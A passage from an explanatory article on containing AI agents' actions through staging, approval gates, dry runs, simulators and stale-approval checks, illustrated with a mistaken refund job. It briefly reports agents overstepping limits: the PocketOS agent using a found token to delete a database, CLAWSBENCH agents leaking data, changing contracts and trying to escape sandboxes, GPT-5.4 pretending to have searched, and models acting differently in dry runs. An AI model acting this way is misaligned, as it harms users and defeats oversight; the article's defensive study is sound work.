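| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100.38 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111.47 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The first two Git methods did badly mainly because they normally ignore files that Git isn't tracking. Adding "clean" removes those files and makes the comparison fairer. The method with "clean" failed only where a step had made a change to a file's permissions that Git doesn't record. Cordon has the quickest rollback but the slowest recovery overall, because it does its bookkeeping before anything goes wrong. The difference is less than a tenth of a second, which hardly matters to an agent that takes half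 a minute per task.

Staging might also make an agent worse at harmless work, for example if the agent mishandled a staged result, but Chen and colleagues found no sign of this. On part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the agent succeeded 87.5% of the time without Cordon and 90.0% with it, a difference equivalent to one extra success in 40 tasks. On part of Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line, it completed every task with and without Cordon. These results are reassuring, though tasks that the agent always completes can't reveal much about small problems.

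### How Atomix decides when to commit

A shop may have several agents working on the same orders. Suppose one of the 200 customers is also returning her purchase, and another agent is processing the return. If the refund agent commits first, the customer may get money for an order that the other agent is about to refund in full. Atomix, the system by Mohammadi and colleagues, therefore adds rules for when a waiting job may commit.

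Atomix groups an agent's reads and effects into a transaction and gives them numbers, called epochs, that record their sequence. It also records which resources the transaction reads or changes, such as an order or a customer record. When every tool call has finished, the orchestrator *seals* the transaction, and nobody can add to it after that. If an agent has staged 200 refunds and requests another after the seal, Atomix rejects the request and aborts the whole transaction. Without a seal, the agent could add a refund after the check had passed the first 200 but before they were released.

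Next, Atomix has to make sure that no earlier work on the same resources is still under way. For each resource *r*, it keeps a number, *frontier(r)*. The orchestrator may raise this number to *e* only when every transaction with an epoch below *e* that touches *r* has finished. If *e(T)* is the highest epoch among the reads and effects of a sealed transaction *T*, then *T* can commit only when

*frontier(r) ≥ e(T)* for every resource *r* that *T* has read or may change.

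Suppose the refund job has epoch 8, and the return has epoch 5 and touches order 117. No other job is using order 118, so its frontier can rise to 8. The frontier of order 117 has to stay at 5 until the return finishes. The refund job waits because 5 is less than 8. Once the return has finished, the orchestrator raises the frontier to 8 and the condition holds. If the return changed the order after the refund agent had read it, Atomix aborts the refund job and retries it with the new data.

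The refund job never waits for itself, because its frontiers depend only on transactions with lower epochs. A job that touches other orders doesn't have to wait for it either, whereas a single lock would make every other job wait. In a test with 64 agents working on separate resources, tasks waited an average of 2.4 seconds with a single lock and not at all with Atomix's frontiers.

Before committing, Atomix can also run a check the developer supplies. If the check passes, Atomix releases the waiting effects and accepts the reversible ones that have already happened. Cordon, by contrast, keeps local changes private until the commit.

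Atomix aborts a job if a call fails, a check fails or the job has read outdated information. It drops the effects that are still waiting, then compensates for those that have already happened, starting with the most recent. It labels the outcome of each effect so that the operator can see whether the clean-up worked, an irreversible effect got out, or something still needs attention.

### What Atomix's tests found

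Mohammadi and colleagues ran Atomix on the retail tasks in τ-bench with GPT-4.1 and gave each tool call a 30% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a lost reply. They counted a task as a clean success only if the agent completed it without leaving duplicates or half-finished work. With Atomix, 57% of tasks were clean successes. The rate was 53% with checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved state and reruns the steps, and between 0% and 7% with six other methods.

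Atomix beat checkpoint replay by only one task, with 17 successes out of 30 against 16. In a larger comparison with fewer faults, Atomix succeeded in 59% of 114 runs and checkpoint replay in 54%, a difference that is also well within chance. Small samples make these percentages unreliable. For example, Atomix scored 60% on 10 tasks with no faults and 73% on 30 tasks with a 10% fault rate, though the faults are unlikely to have helped. So Atomix recovers from faults about as well as checkpoint replay, and both do much better than the other methods under heavy faults.

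Checkpoint replay handles irreversible effects badly because rerunning a step can send the same email again. In a test of 500 attempts to send a message from a job that later aborted, Atomix released none of the messages, checkpoint replay released 200, and a saga released 400. Every method released all 500 messages from valid jobs, so Atomix wasn't just blocking everything.

Two other methods also released none of the 500 invalid messages, after the researchers had written special code for the email tool. Atomix has the advantage of needing less code for each tool than they do. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote simplified versions of all the competing methods, so the results don't cover commercial products. Zero failures in 500 is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.7%.

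Like Cordon, Atomix does not itself check whether a refund is correct. When the researchers gave it 22 jobs with invalid content, it committed all of them, but it committed none once a suitable check ran before the commit. The wrong-column job also has invalid content, so without such a check Atomix would wait for other agents to finish with the orders, release each refund exactly once, and overpay by $14,400.

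### How large should a transaction be?

Atomix can't guarantee that a group of irreversible effects will all succeed. For example, it has to release 200 refunds one at a time, and the 120th may fail because the customer has closed her account. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records what has gone out, leaving 119 customers with refunds and 81 without. Other runtimes have the same limit, because a runtime can't make separate outside services act together unless the services support it, and most payment and email services don't.

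The shop could reduce the damage by giving each customer a separate transaction with one refund, one ledger correction and one email. Then a closed account would hold up only one customer. But each $80 refund would look fine when checked alone, and the mistake is only obvious from the $16,000 total. A sensible compromise is to check all 200 transactions together and then release them one customer at a time. The shop would need to keep the list fixed between the check and the release, for the same reason that Atomix seals a transaction.

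### When changes have to take effect at once

Some agents can't do their work in a staging area. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent repairing a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers that runs a company's programs. The agent needs to apply a change to the live cluster to find out whether it fixes the problem, because a private copy of the settings wouldn't show how the running programs respond, and nobody can copy the whole live system for each agent.

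CoAgent is a system for several agents that work on the same live system at once. It lets most changes take effect immediately, but requires each tool that makes them to have three steps:

1. **Prepare** saves everything needed to undo the change.
2. **Execute** makes the change.
3. **Reverse** restores the previous state, using what the first step saved.

Before a command deletes a database, the prepare step saves the database's structure and all its rows, because the deletion destroys the information needed to undo it. CoAgent keeps this copy until the agent's work commits, and then deletes it. Making a new copy is safer than relying on the gate described earlier, which only checked for a recent backup before allowing a deletion, but copying a large database takes time and storage space.

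CoAgent uses the reverse step mainly to keep agents from interfering with one another. It assigns the agents an order at the start and aims for the result they would have produced by working one after another. If a later agent makes a change too early, CoAgent can undo it, apply the earlier agent's change and then deal with the later one. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides whether its work needs fixing.

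Emails and payments have no reverse step, so CoAgent refuses these calls until every agent earlier in the order has committed. This protects only against conflicts between agents, although it resembles an outbox. If the refund agent were working alone, it would have no earlier agent to wait for, and the $16,000 would go out immediately. A shop using CoAgent would still need a reviewer for the refunds.

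Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten pairs of tasks, running each pair ten times. They took one task in each pair from an existing test suite and designed the other to conflict with it. When the agents ran together without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. CoAgent came within about 5% of the result for agents working one after another, and was 1.4 times as fast. In the 5 of its 100 trials that went wrong, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered.

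A traditional database method, which restarts a whole task after a conflict, was slower than running the agents one after another and used 1.83 times as much text. Restarting a database transaction takes milliseconds, but restarting an agent can waste minutes of reasoning. Staging systems could have the same problem, since Atomix also discards a job that has read outdated information. The pairs were built to conflict, though, so ordinary jobs should need fewer restarts. Smaller transactions would also reduce the work lost in each restart.

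In a separate test on 71 tasks, CoAgent built new tools as the agents needed them. Twelve of these tools changed the system, and all twelve had a reverse script that could run. That suggests undo is practical for many administrative changes, such as changing how many copies of a program should be running. However, a reverse script can't undo every effect on users. If a bad change takes the shop's checkout offline for five minutes, reversing it won't bring back the customers who left.

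### Where the gate has to sit

These systems can hold only effects that pass through them. Chen and colleagues limit Cordon's guarantees to operations it can observe. When a tool can't provide a description of what it will do, Cordon either rejects the call or records that the call crossed the boundary. Rejecting the call is safer because recording it doesn't reverse its effects, such as a payment.

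Cordon's sandbox might also have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which the agent requested from the command line. In the sandbox, that request would have failed unless someone had given the command network access and put Railway's address on the list of permitted hosts. But the address might well have been on the list if the agent needed Railway for its normal work.

The gate also needs correct information about each tool. A wrong effect class can let an email out, and Mohammadi and colleagues found a similar problem with the list of resources that a tool touches. Atomix allowed conflicting changes in 66 of 200 trials when the list was too short. A list that was too long caused no conflicts but reduced the amount of work done in parallel. The frontiers depend on correct information too. All 200 test transactions committed out of order when the orchestrator raised the frontiers too early,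 and all 200 got stuck when it never raised them. As with effect classes, developers who aren't sure should choose the more cautious setting, which here means the longer list and the later release.

Even a gate that has the right information can let actions through while it waits for approval. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, the pause held the branch of work that had asked for approval but not calls running in parallel. If the agent asks for approval of a refund and sends the confirmation email at the same time, the customer gets an email promising the refund even if the manager rejects it. A faster decision wouldn't prevent this, because the email goes out as the pause begins.

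Khan describes this as a mismatch between what people expect a pause to do and what the frameworks provide, and leaves the developers to say whether it's a bug. Running independent steps in parallel saves time, and pausing one step doesn't automatically stop the others. But someone who puts an approval step before a payment surely expects related actions to wait too.

It's unclear how often this causes trouble in practice. On ordinary customer-service tasks, the models mostly took consequential actions one at a time, so the fault could rarely occur. On tasks chosen to trigger it, an action took effect despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. Khan also collected public bug reports but found none from users who had seen a parallel action go ahead during a pause, though such users might not have realised what had happened.

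His repair is a gate that runs as a separate program, outside the agent framework. Every tool has to ask this gate for permission before it acts, so it no longer matters whether the framework pauses everything. The gate follows four rules:

- It holds an action that needs approval until someone decides.
- It refuses a rejected action, even if the agent asks again.
- It releases each action only once, so a job that resumes after a pause can't repeat a refund.
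- After someone cancels a job, it refuses all further actions from that job, including late requests from calls that were already running.

The gate has to recognise repeated requests so that it releases each action only once. A request name such as "refund for order 117" works well because it stays the same when the job restarts. If the software generates a new name for every attempt, the gate will treat a repeated refund as a new one.

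With this gate in place, none of the 1,200 runs let an effect through during the pause. Khan was testing his own gate, and the result holds only if nothing bypasses it. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, that tool will act without permission. Khan therefore suggests also restricting the network so that the agent's tools can reach only the gate. A forgotten tool then produces an error when it first tries to contact an outside service, and somebody can fix it. Changes to shared files need a separate restriction because they don't use the network.

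For payments, the shop could also give the payment service's password to the gate but not the agent. The agent could then request a refund but not issue one, unless it found another copy of the password, as the PocketOS agent found a token.

Khan's gate decides on one action at a time, so the manager would see the $16,000 total only if the shop also grouped the refunds into one batch, as Cordon does.

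## What can a dry run show, and what does it miss?

In a dry run, the agent discards the rehearsal and does the job again for real, so the reviewer approves a forecast, whereas a staging area holds the finished work until a commit puts it into effect. The quality of the forecast depends largely on how much of the action the software carries out during the rehearsal.

| Type of dry run | What the software executes | What it catches | What it can't see |
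|---|---|---|---|
| Form check | Nothing | Missing or malformed details in a call | Whether a well-formed call is the right one |
| Computed difference | The calculation, but not the change | Wrong scope, surprising defaults, missing permissions | How outside services will respond |
| Simulated reply | Nothing real, as a model writes the tool's reply | Incomplete plans, wrong tools | Facts that only the real system holds |
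| Working copy | The whole action, on a duplicate | Faults that appear only when the programs run | Anything that differs between the copy and the original |

### Checking the form of a call

The simplest dry run checks a call against the tool's schema, a formal description of the inputs the tool accepts. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation system that starts with such a check. Its rules confirm that the tool exists, that the call includes every required input and no unknown ones, and that each value has the right type and falls within any stated limits. A refund request would fail if it lacked an order number or gave "eighty dollars" where the tool expects a number. In the paper's tests, the rules caught every error of this sort.

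But a value can have the right form and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a share price tool that expects a stock symbol such as AAPL. "Apple Inc." is also text, so it passes the rules. Gecko therefore has a language model read the tool's description and judge whether each value makes sense. Depending on the model, this found between 63% and 71% of such errors and never rejected a correct value. The prompt tells the model to accept a value when it is unsure, which probably helps explain both results. A refund of $80 instead of $8 would likely pass too, because $80 is a sensible amount for an $80 order.

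A dry run on the user's own computer also misses any rule that only the server applies. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) gives the example of names for custom resources, which are objects of a type that users define. Only the server validates these names, so a local dry run can accept a name that the server will later refuse.

### Computing the difference

The Kubernetes developers solved this with a server-side dry run. The user sends the real request with a "dry run" marker, and the server processes it as usual but doesn't save the result. According to Knative, an add-on for Kubernetes, the server still fills in default values and checks quotas and permissions. The user can then see what the server would have saved, which often differs from what they sent. The Kubernetes developers explain that defaults can put unexpected values in empty fields, other programs can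 change the request, and merging two lists can produce a surprising order.

Terraform, a program that sets up servers and other infrastructure from a written description, has a similar feature. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* explains that the "plan" command shows the intended changes without making them. The output ends with a count of what Terraform would add, change and destroy.

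A count like this would help with the refund job. Suppose the agent reads the right column this time but selects every order from the week of the pricing bug. The preview lists 212 customers, but the manager said 200. The extra 12 ordered before the bug appeared, so the shop owes them nothing. At $8 each, the 212 refunds come to $1,696, so the $2,000 daily limit suggested earlier wouldn't stop the job. The mismatch in the count shows that the filter is wrong.

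The count helps only because the manager gave a number to compare it with. If the instruction had been to refund "everyone affected", 212 would have looked as good as 200. A filter could also leave out twelve of the right customers, include twelve of the wrong ones, and still return exactly 200. The reviewer should check some of the names as well as the total.

After the agent corrects the filter, the preview shows 200 refunds of $8. It can't show that the payment provider will reject 15 of them, for example because those customers have closed their card accounts. The shop's database contains the orders, but the provider decides whether a refund goes through, and the preview doesn't contact the provider. A Kubernetes dry run has the same limitation. According to Knative, a server-side dry run starts no programs and doesn't contact external systems.

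Terraform marks values that can't be determined until the plan is applied. In a sample plan from HashiCorp, the ID of a random name that Terraform hasn't generated yet appears as "(known after apply)". The refund preview could label the provider's answer the same way, to remind the developer to have the agent write each email after the provider replies. Otherwise 15 customers would get an email about a refund that never arrives.

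A dry run can also have real effects. Kubernetes lets companies attach webhooks, outside programs that check or change each request, and a webhook might update a record or send a message whenever it runs. Under *KEP-576*, a Kubernetes design proposal, the server rejects a dry run that involves a webhook unless the webhook's developer has declared it safe for dry runs. This is a better default than in Railway's deletion code, where a request with missing information skipped the delay.

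### How Gecko simulates a tool's reply

Many tools have no preview, but a language model can read a tool's description and write the reply the tool might give. Gecko uses this to let an agent try out a plan and revise it before using the real tools. Otherwise the agent would have to learn from its mistakes on the real tools, which might charge for each call or send an email that can't be unsent.

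For each attempt, Gecko goes through four steps:

1. It checks the agent's call as described above and returns an error message if something is wrong.
2. If the call is valid, a model writes a reply in the tool's format that fits the earlier replies.
3. A model updates a written summary of the task so far. If a shopping cart held three apples and the agent removed one, the summary now lists two.
4. When the agent has finished, a model acting as judge turns the user's request into a checklist, decides whether the attempt meets it, and reports anything missing.

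For tasks that change data, the judge's checklist must include whether the agent changed only what the user asked for. The judge must also redo any arithmetic, because its instructions are not to trust the agent's.

If the attempt fails, the agent gets the judge's comments and starts again from the same initial state. In the main tests, it could retry up to three times. Once the judge accepts a plan, the software adds it to the user's request, and the agent does the job with the real tools, using the plan as a guide.

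### Does rehearsing in Gecko help?

Zhang and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests whether a model makes the right tool calls, and τ²-bench has agents handle customer requests for a shop and an airline. The rehearsals improved the overall score of every model they tried. Three of the models show the range:

| Model | Berkeley, without Gecko | Berkeley, with Gecko | τ²-bench, without Gecko | τ²-bench, with Gecko |
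|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 84.6% | 54.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 80.0% | 85.2% | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 81.1% | 85.5% | 87.9% |

The gains on τ²-bench are smaller for the stronger models. GPT-5.5 completed about three more of the 114 shop tasks and one more of the 50 airline tasks. A gain that small would mean little on its own, but it is more convincing because all the models improved.

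Most of Gecko's benefit seems to come from judging the whole plan. On a set of longer Berkeley tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time alone and 72% with Gecko. It still reached 70.5% when the researchers removed the checks on individual calls, but only 61.5% when they replaced the judge with a rule that accepted any plan containing a tool call.

In a separate test, though, the judge accepted one in eight failed plans. The proportion was the same whether the tool replies were real or simulated, so better simulation wouldn't necessarily fix this. The judge rejected 8.7% of good plans when the replies were simulated, compared with 3.3% when they were real.

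Rehearsing also takes time and money. On simple Berkeley tasks, allowing three retries raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 92.25% to 96.5%, but it also raised the average time per task from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds and the average cost from 1 to 2.6 cents. Most of the improvement came from the first retry, so a developer could allow only one. On the airline tasks, GPT-5-mini processed about three times as much text with Gecko as without it, and its success rate rose from 57% to 65%. Running the agent five times and taking a majority vote used even more text and reached only 59%. Rehearsal therefore looks like a reasonable use of the extra computing power.

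As containment, however, Gecko is incomplete. If every rehearsal fails, the agent uses the real tools anyway, without a plan. This makes sense on a benchmark, where a failed task harms nobody. A shop should instead hold the job after repeated failures until a person has looked at it.

### Which replies should be real?

A simulator can't reproduce the contents of a database it has no access to. Gecko prompts its model to invent realistic records when the agent requests data that isn't available. In a fully simulated refund job, the customers would be fictional, so a count of 212 or 200 wouldn't show how many real customers the job would affect.

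For τ²-bench, Zhang and colleagues therefore let the agent look things up in the real database and simulated only the actions that change something. In a comparison using GPT-5-mini, the agent scored 65.3% without rehearsal, 67.4% when everything was simulated, and 71.8% when the lookups were real. The shop's agent could likewise rehearse with real orders, since looking them up is harmless, and simulate the refunds, ledger entries and emails.

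Even then, the 15 rejected refunds would appear to succeed. The model is prompted to report that a change succeeded unless this contradicts information it already has, and the shop's records don't show that those card accounts have closed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Gecko is less suitable for tools that depend on hidden databases or rapidly changing information.

### How often does a simulation mislead?

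In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared simulated replies with real ones for 50 recorded calls to Lark, a workplace app with chat and calendars. Of these calls, 25 had succeeded and 25 had failed. A simulator with access only to Lark's documentation matched the real outcome in 29 cases (58%), while random guessing would average 25. It reported 8 of the failures as successes and 13 of the successes as failures.

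For a dry run, the 8 missed failures are more serious than the 13 false alarms, because they give the reviewer false confidence, whereas false alarms would mostly waste time. Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to restrictions the model made up. Gecko's instruction to assume success should reduce such false alarms, but it would probably also lead the dry run to miss more real failures.

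Their other simulator did much better, with 47 of 50 correct. To build it, the researchers sent valid and deliberately faulty calls to the real app and recorded the replies. A language model then wrote a program that reproduced the app's behaviour, including its error messages. The difference between the simulators is too large to be due to chance, but the test covers only one app, and the researchers gave both simulators the correct starting data, which a live dry run may not have.

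The shop could build a similar simulator from its old payment records, including the rejected refunds. The simulator could then produce realistic rejections at roughly the rate the shop should expect, which would be a good test of whether the agent handles them properly. It still wouldn't show which 15 customers have closed their accounts.

### What a realism score of 49.5% means

Researchers at OpenAI have improved simulated replies in a different setting, where they were testing a model before release rather than previewing particular actions for a user. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues wanted to estimate how often a new model would misbehave. They took the beginnings of real sessions with an older model and let the new model continue them. They faced a similar problem, because an untested model with access to real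 tools could cause the damage they were trying to predict, so they had another model write the tools' replies.

In the realism test, a judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the beginning of a session and two continuations in random order, one real and one using simulated tools, and had to pick the real one. The realism score is the percentage of pairs in which the judge picked the simulation. A score of 0% means the judge always spotted the simulation, and a score of 50%, called parity, means it did no better than chance.

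Without extra help, the simulator scored 11.6%, so the judge caught it almost nine times in ten. The score rose to 49.5% when the researchers gave the simulator four kinds of additional context:

- the original session, including the replies that the real tools had given
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run some commands for real
- a database of tool calls and replies from other sessions
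- read-only access to network services

The sessions came from a set of about 120,000 in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. Each kind of context appeared to help on its own, and using them together appeared to help more.

The score shows that the simulated sessions look real, at least to this judge, but not that half the replies are correct or that any particular reply matches what the real tool would have returned. The reply "Refund accepted" looks realistic, but it would be false for 15 customers. Wang and colleagues' comparison with recorded results is therefore more useful for judging a dry run.

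The shop would also struggle to match these conditions. OpenAI was replaying old sessions, so the simulator could often reuse a reply from the original, but a new refund job has no recorded replies to reuse. The other three kinds of context are easier to provide, and two of them replace some of the guessing with real code or real data.

In another part of the study, Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator in ordinary ChatGPT conversations while acting as if it had done a search. Their estimate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute this and most of their other large errors to differences between the test setup and the real one, and say they have since fixed the likely main cause. A model may also behave differently when it takes a situation for a dry run.

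### Running the job on a working copy

The most thorough dry run carries out the whole job on a duplicate of the system. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built working copies of Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive to test office agents in *CLAWSBENCH*. Each copy has its own database and accepts the same kinds of request as the original. The software saves the database before a task and compares it with the database afterwards. This shows which emails the agent deleted or which files it shared, regardless of what the agent reports.

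In the copies, agents could misbehave without causing harm. Even with detailed instructions for using the services, they took unsafe actions at rates of 7% to 33%, depending on the model and the software around it. These included leaking confidential data and changing contracts without telling anyone.

A working copy would also reveal faults that appear only when the programs run, which a list of planned refunds can't show. For example, the shop's ledger program might reject a second correction to the same order, or the email template might print the amount as "$8.0".

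However, the copy has to behave like the original. Li and colleagues compared their copies with replies recorded from real accounts, and found and fixed 11 recurring types of bug. They also documented 65 peculiarities of the real services. They worked hard to make their copies accurate, so a shop that builds one in an afternoon should expect more differences. The shop also can't copy data that other companies hold. If the payment provider offers a test system, that system may well accept made-up cards, but it won't show which real customers have closed their accounts.

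The copy also has to be properly isolated, which PocketOS's staging environment wasn't. Li and colleagues observed attempts to get out of the sandbox, among other unsafe behaviours. The copy should therefore have no network connection to the real system and contain no passwords that work on it.

A simplified copy of the system may be enough to answer a narrow question. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a security system that uses a lightweight model of the company's network to try out its response to an attack. This could show, for instance, that disconnecting a suspicious machine would cut off the only DNS server, which other computers need to find addresses on the network. The paper reports no results for this step, so it is unclear how many such mistakes it would catch.

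### Why the agent's own forecast isn't enough

If a tool has no preview and nobody has built a simulator or a copy, the reviewer can only ask the agent what the call will do. The agent's written answer is a guess, based on the same understanding that produced the call. An agent with the wrong filter might well write "This will refund the 200 affected customers", because the manager gave that number and the agent believes its filter is right. By its own account, the PocketOS agent made a similar guess about its deletion.

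A tool can run the filter against the database and count the matches, so its answer of 212 doesn't depend on what the agent believes. The preview should use the same code as the real run to select customers and calculate amounts. If a developer writes the preview separately, the two versions can become different over time, and the reviewer may approve a list that doesn't match what the real run does.

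### Binding the real run to the preview

Even with shared code, the agent might change something between the preview and the real run. It could write the filter slightly differently the second time and refund 212 customers after the reviewer approved 200.

Terraform has a good solution to this. A user can save a plan as a file and pass it to the "apply" command, which then carries out exactly those changes. Without a saved plan, HashiCorp explains, the command makes a new one and prompts the user to confirm it, unless the user has turned off the approval step.

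A refund tool could do the same with a preview token, a code that identifies one stored list of refunds:

1. The agent sends its filter to the preview function. The tool selects the customers, calculates the amounts and stores the list.
2. The tool returns the list to the agent, together with a token.
3. The gate uses the token to fetch the stored list and shows it to the reviewer, who approves or refuses it.
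4. If the reviewer approves, the agent sends only the token to the refund function. The tool pays the refunds on the stored list and then cancels the token.

The agent can't change a name or an amount after the approval, because the last call has no place to enter one. Cancelling the token prevents a repeated call from paying everyone twice. The reviewer has to see the stored list, since the agent's summary could repeat the original mistake. The developer also has to remove any older refund function that accepts a customer and an amount directly, because the agent could use it to skip the preview.

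The token fixes what the shop will ask the provider to do, but the provider can still refuse, and a customer's situation can change after the preview. When the provider rejects 15 refunds, the tool should report them as failed and leave them for a person or a new preview. If the agent instead sent the money another way, such as store credit, it would be doing something the reviewer never saw.

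## What if the world changes between approval and action?

Suppose the manager approves the 200 refunds of $8 at five in the afternoon, and the gate releases them at nine the next morning. In the meantime, one customer phones to complain about the overcharge and a clerk refunds her on the spot, so the approved refund would now pay her twice. Another customer updates his address, but his refund is still correct.

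Any pattern that adds time between approval and action can let an approved action go stale in this way. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race, in which software checks a fact, the fact changes, and the software acts on the old answer. Atomix's frontiers prevent some of these races between agents, but they don't cover changes made by people, such as a clerk on the phone.

Ordinary software has the same problem. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how a stale check led to a major outage in October 2025. Several copies of a program maintain the internet addresses for DynamoDB, an Amazon database service. Before a copy starts to apply a new plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use. One copy correctly found that its plan was newer, but then ran into long delays. Meanwhile, a second copy applied an even newer plan. The first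 copy then overwrote that plan with its older one, and the second copy's clean-up deleted the older plan as outdated. This removed every address for the service's main entry point in the region. Customers couldn't make new connections for almost three hours, and problems in other services lasted until the following afternoon.

### How quickly does an approval go stale?

A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose changes that matter to the batch arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance of at least one such change in *t* hours is

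*1 − e^(−λt)*.

If something relevant happens to one of the 200 refunds every ten hours on average, λ is 0.1 per hour. The chance that at least one refund has gone stale is 33% after 4 hours and 80% after 16. Over a weekend, from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, it is more than 99%.

The rate behind these figures is made up, and real changes don't arrive evenly. For example, customers who discover an overcharge may all phone on the same morning. A shop could estimate its own rate by counting how many refunds in past batches had changed by the time they went out.

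In the model, a batch goes stale much faster than the individual refunds in it. After 16 hours, each refund still has a 99.2% chance of being unaffected, and on average fewer than two of the 200 have changed. If the shop threw away the whole batch whenever one refund changed, it would waste about 198 good ones. Each replacement batch would face the same 16-hour wait, with only a 20% chance of getting through unchanged, so the shop would need about five attempts on average.

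### Three checks at the moment of commit

Instead of relying on the old approval alone, the gate can run another check just before it releases a refund. There are three main options:

1. **Has anything changed?** The runtime keeps one counter for the whole system, which goes up with every change. If the counter has moved since the agent read the data, the gate blocks the refund.
2. **Has this record changed?** Each order has its own version number, and the gate blocks the refund if that number has moved.
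3. **Do the conditions that made the action safe still hold?** The gate tests the current data against a list of conditions, for example that the order has an $8 overcharge and that nobody has refunded it yet.

If the shop keeps the customer's address and the refund status in the same order record, the checks give these results:

| Check | Customer refunded by phone | Customer with a new address | The other 198 customers |
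|---|---|---|---|
| Has anything changed? | Blocks the refund | Blocks it needlessly | Blocks them needlessly |
| Has this record changed? | Blocks the refund | Blocks it needlessly | Releases them |
| Do the conditions still hold? | Blocks the refund | Releases it | Releases them |

The check should be part of the same step as the change it protects. If the software reads an order, confirms that it hasn't been refunded, and then updates it in a separate step, a clerk can still change the order between the two steps. Databases offer a conditional write for this purpose, a single command such as "mark this order as refunded, but only if it isn't already".

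### ShiftGuard's comparison

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared the three checks using a test system called ShiftGuard. It covers 16 operations an agent might carry out on a company's computer systems, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting someone access. The researchers wrote down the conditions that make each operation safe. For example, an agent may promote a data snapshot, making it the official copy, only if the snapshot has passed validation, its data is intact, company policy allows the promotion and nobody has already promoted it.

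The researchers then changed something after the agent read the data but before it wrote. Some changes made the operation unsafe, for example because the snapshot failed a new validation. Others updated the same record harmlessly, such as by giving it a new audit number. The rest added a note to a monitoring log without changing the record.

The main test ran on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, with another program making each change at the worst possible moment. Each check went through 3,520 scripted trials, of which 1,600 had a harmful change, 1,600 had a harmless one and 320 had none.

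| Check | Harmless changes blocked | Unsafe writes, of all trials | Safe completions, of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anything changed? | 100% | 0% | 29.0% |
| Has this record changed? | 80% | 0% | 38.1% |
| Do the conditions still hold? | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| No check at the point of the write | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% |

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* recommends measuring how often a gate blocks valid actions as well as how often it allows invalid ones, because a gate can avoid every invalid action by refusing everything. Here, none of the three checks allowed an unsafe write, so they differ only in how much valid work they blocked. Each took a median of less than 0.2 milliseconds, so speed is no reason to choose a cruder check.

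The percentages depend on the mix of trials, which the researchers chose. The 45.5% is all 1,600 trials with a harmful change. The 80% comes from the second check blocking exactly the 1,280 of 1,600 harmless changes that touched the record. Safe completion is also a generous measure, since it includes cases in which the other program had already done the job. The first check released only the 320 operations where nothing had changed, and the rest of its 29.0% is cases the other program had already completed.

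A program that checked the conditions first and wrote in a separate step also failed in 45.5% of the trials, because the change always came between the check and the write. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of its attempts were unsafe, whereas writing without a check was unsafe in 66% of attempts in one busy setting. So a separate last-minute check removes most of the danger, and a conditional write removes the rest.

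Zheng and colleagues also replayed 3,456 proposals from three small language models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B. The three checks safely completed 34.1%, 41.7% and 73.3% of these, and 39.3% were unsafe without a check. Two larger models behaved similarly in a simulated version of the test. A better model has little advantage because the change happens after it has read the data. Asking the model how sure it is doesn't help, for the same reason. The models nearly always reported high confidence, and their confidence predicted the outcome about as well as chance.

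### Why the model shouldn't supply the version number

The second check compares the record's current version with the version the agent saw. Some tools require the agent to supply the version it saw, and a language model can copy that number wrongly even when it has just read it. If the agent read the order at version 17 but writes 18, the check should fail. But if the clerk's phone refund has meanwhile moved the order to version 18, the numbers match and the agent refunds the customer a second time.

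In the replay, 4.9% of proposals led to unsafe writes when the model supplied the version. Nearly all of these came from Phi-4-mini, which gave a different version from the one it had received in 43.7% of its proposals. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the same weakness. There were no unsafe writes when the runtime instead recorded the version as it delivered the data and used that number for the check.

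This is an easy fix. The model shouldn't have to repeat a number the software already has, which is also why the preview token spares the agent from retyping the approved amounts.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The third check catches only the hazards that its list of conditions covers. Zheng and colleagues tested it on five hazards deliberately left off the list, and all five got through in every trial. In one, the agent deleted a supposedly unused file just after another job had started to use it. In another, the agent granted access after the approval for it had expired. We can't tell how common such omissions are, but the test shows that nothing else catches the hazards they let through.

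The two cruder checks stopped three of the five hazards, because the change had touched the record. They missed the other two, in which the important fact was in a different table. The third check therefore gives less protection but raises fewer false alarms. That seems a good trade for $8 refunds. For a rare $5,000 refund, the shop might prefer to use the second check and have someone look at the order again after any change.

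*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called ATR, which records the facts a pending action depends on and rechecks the relevant conditions if those facts change. The researchers randomly removed the link to the one critical fact in 1%, 5% and 10% of unsafe trials. ATR then wrongly allowed 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of the actions, so almost every missing link let an unsafe action through.

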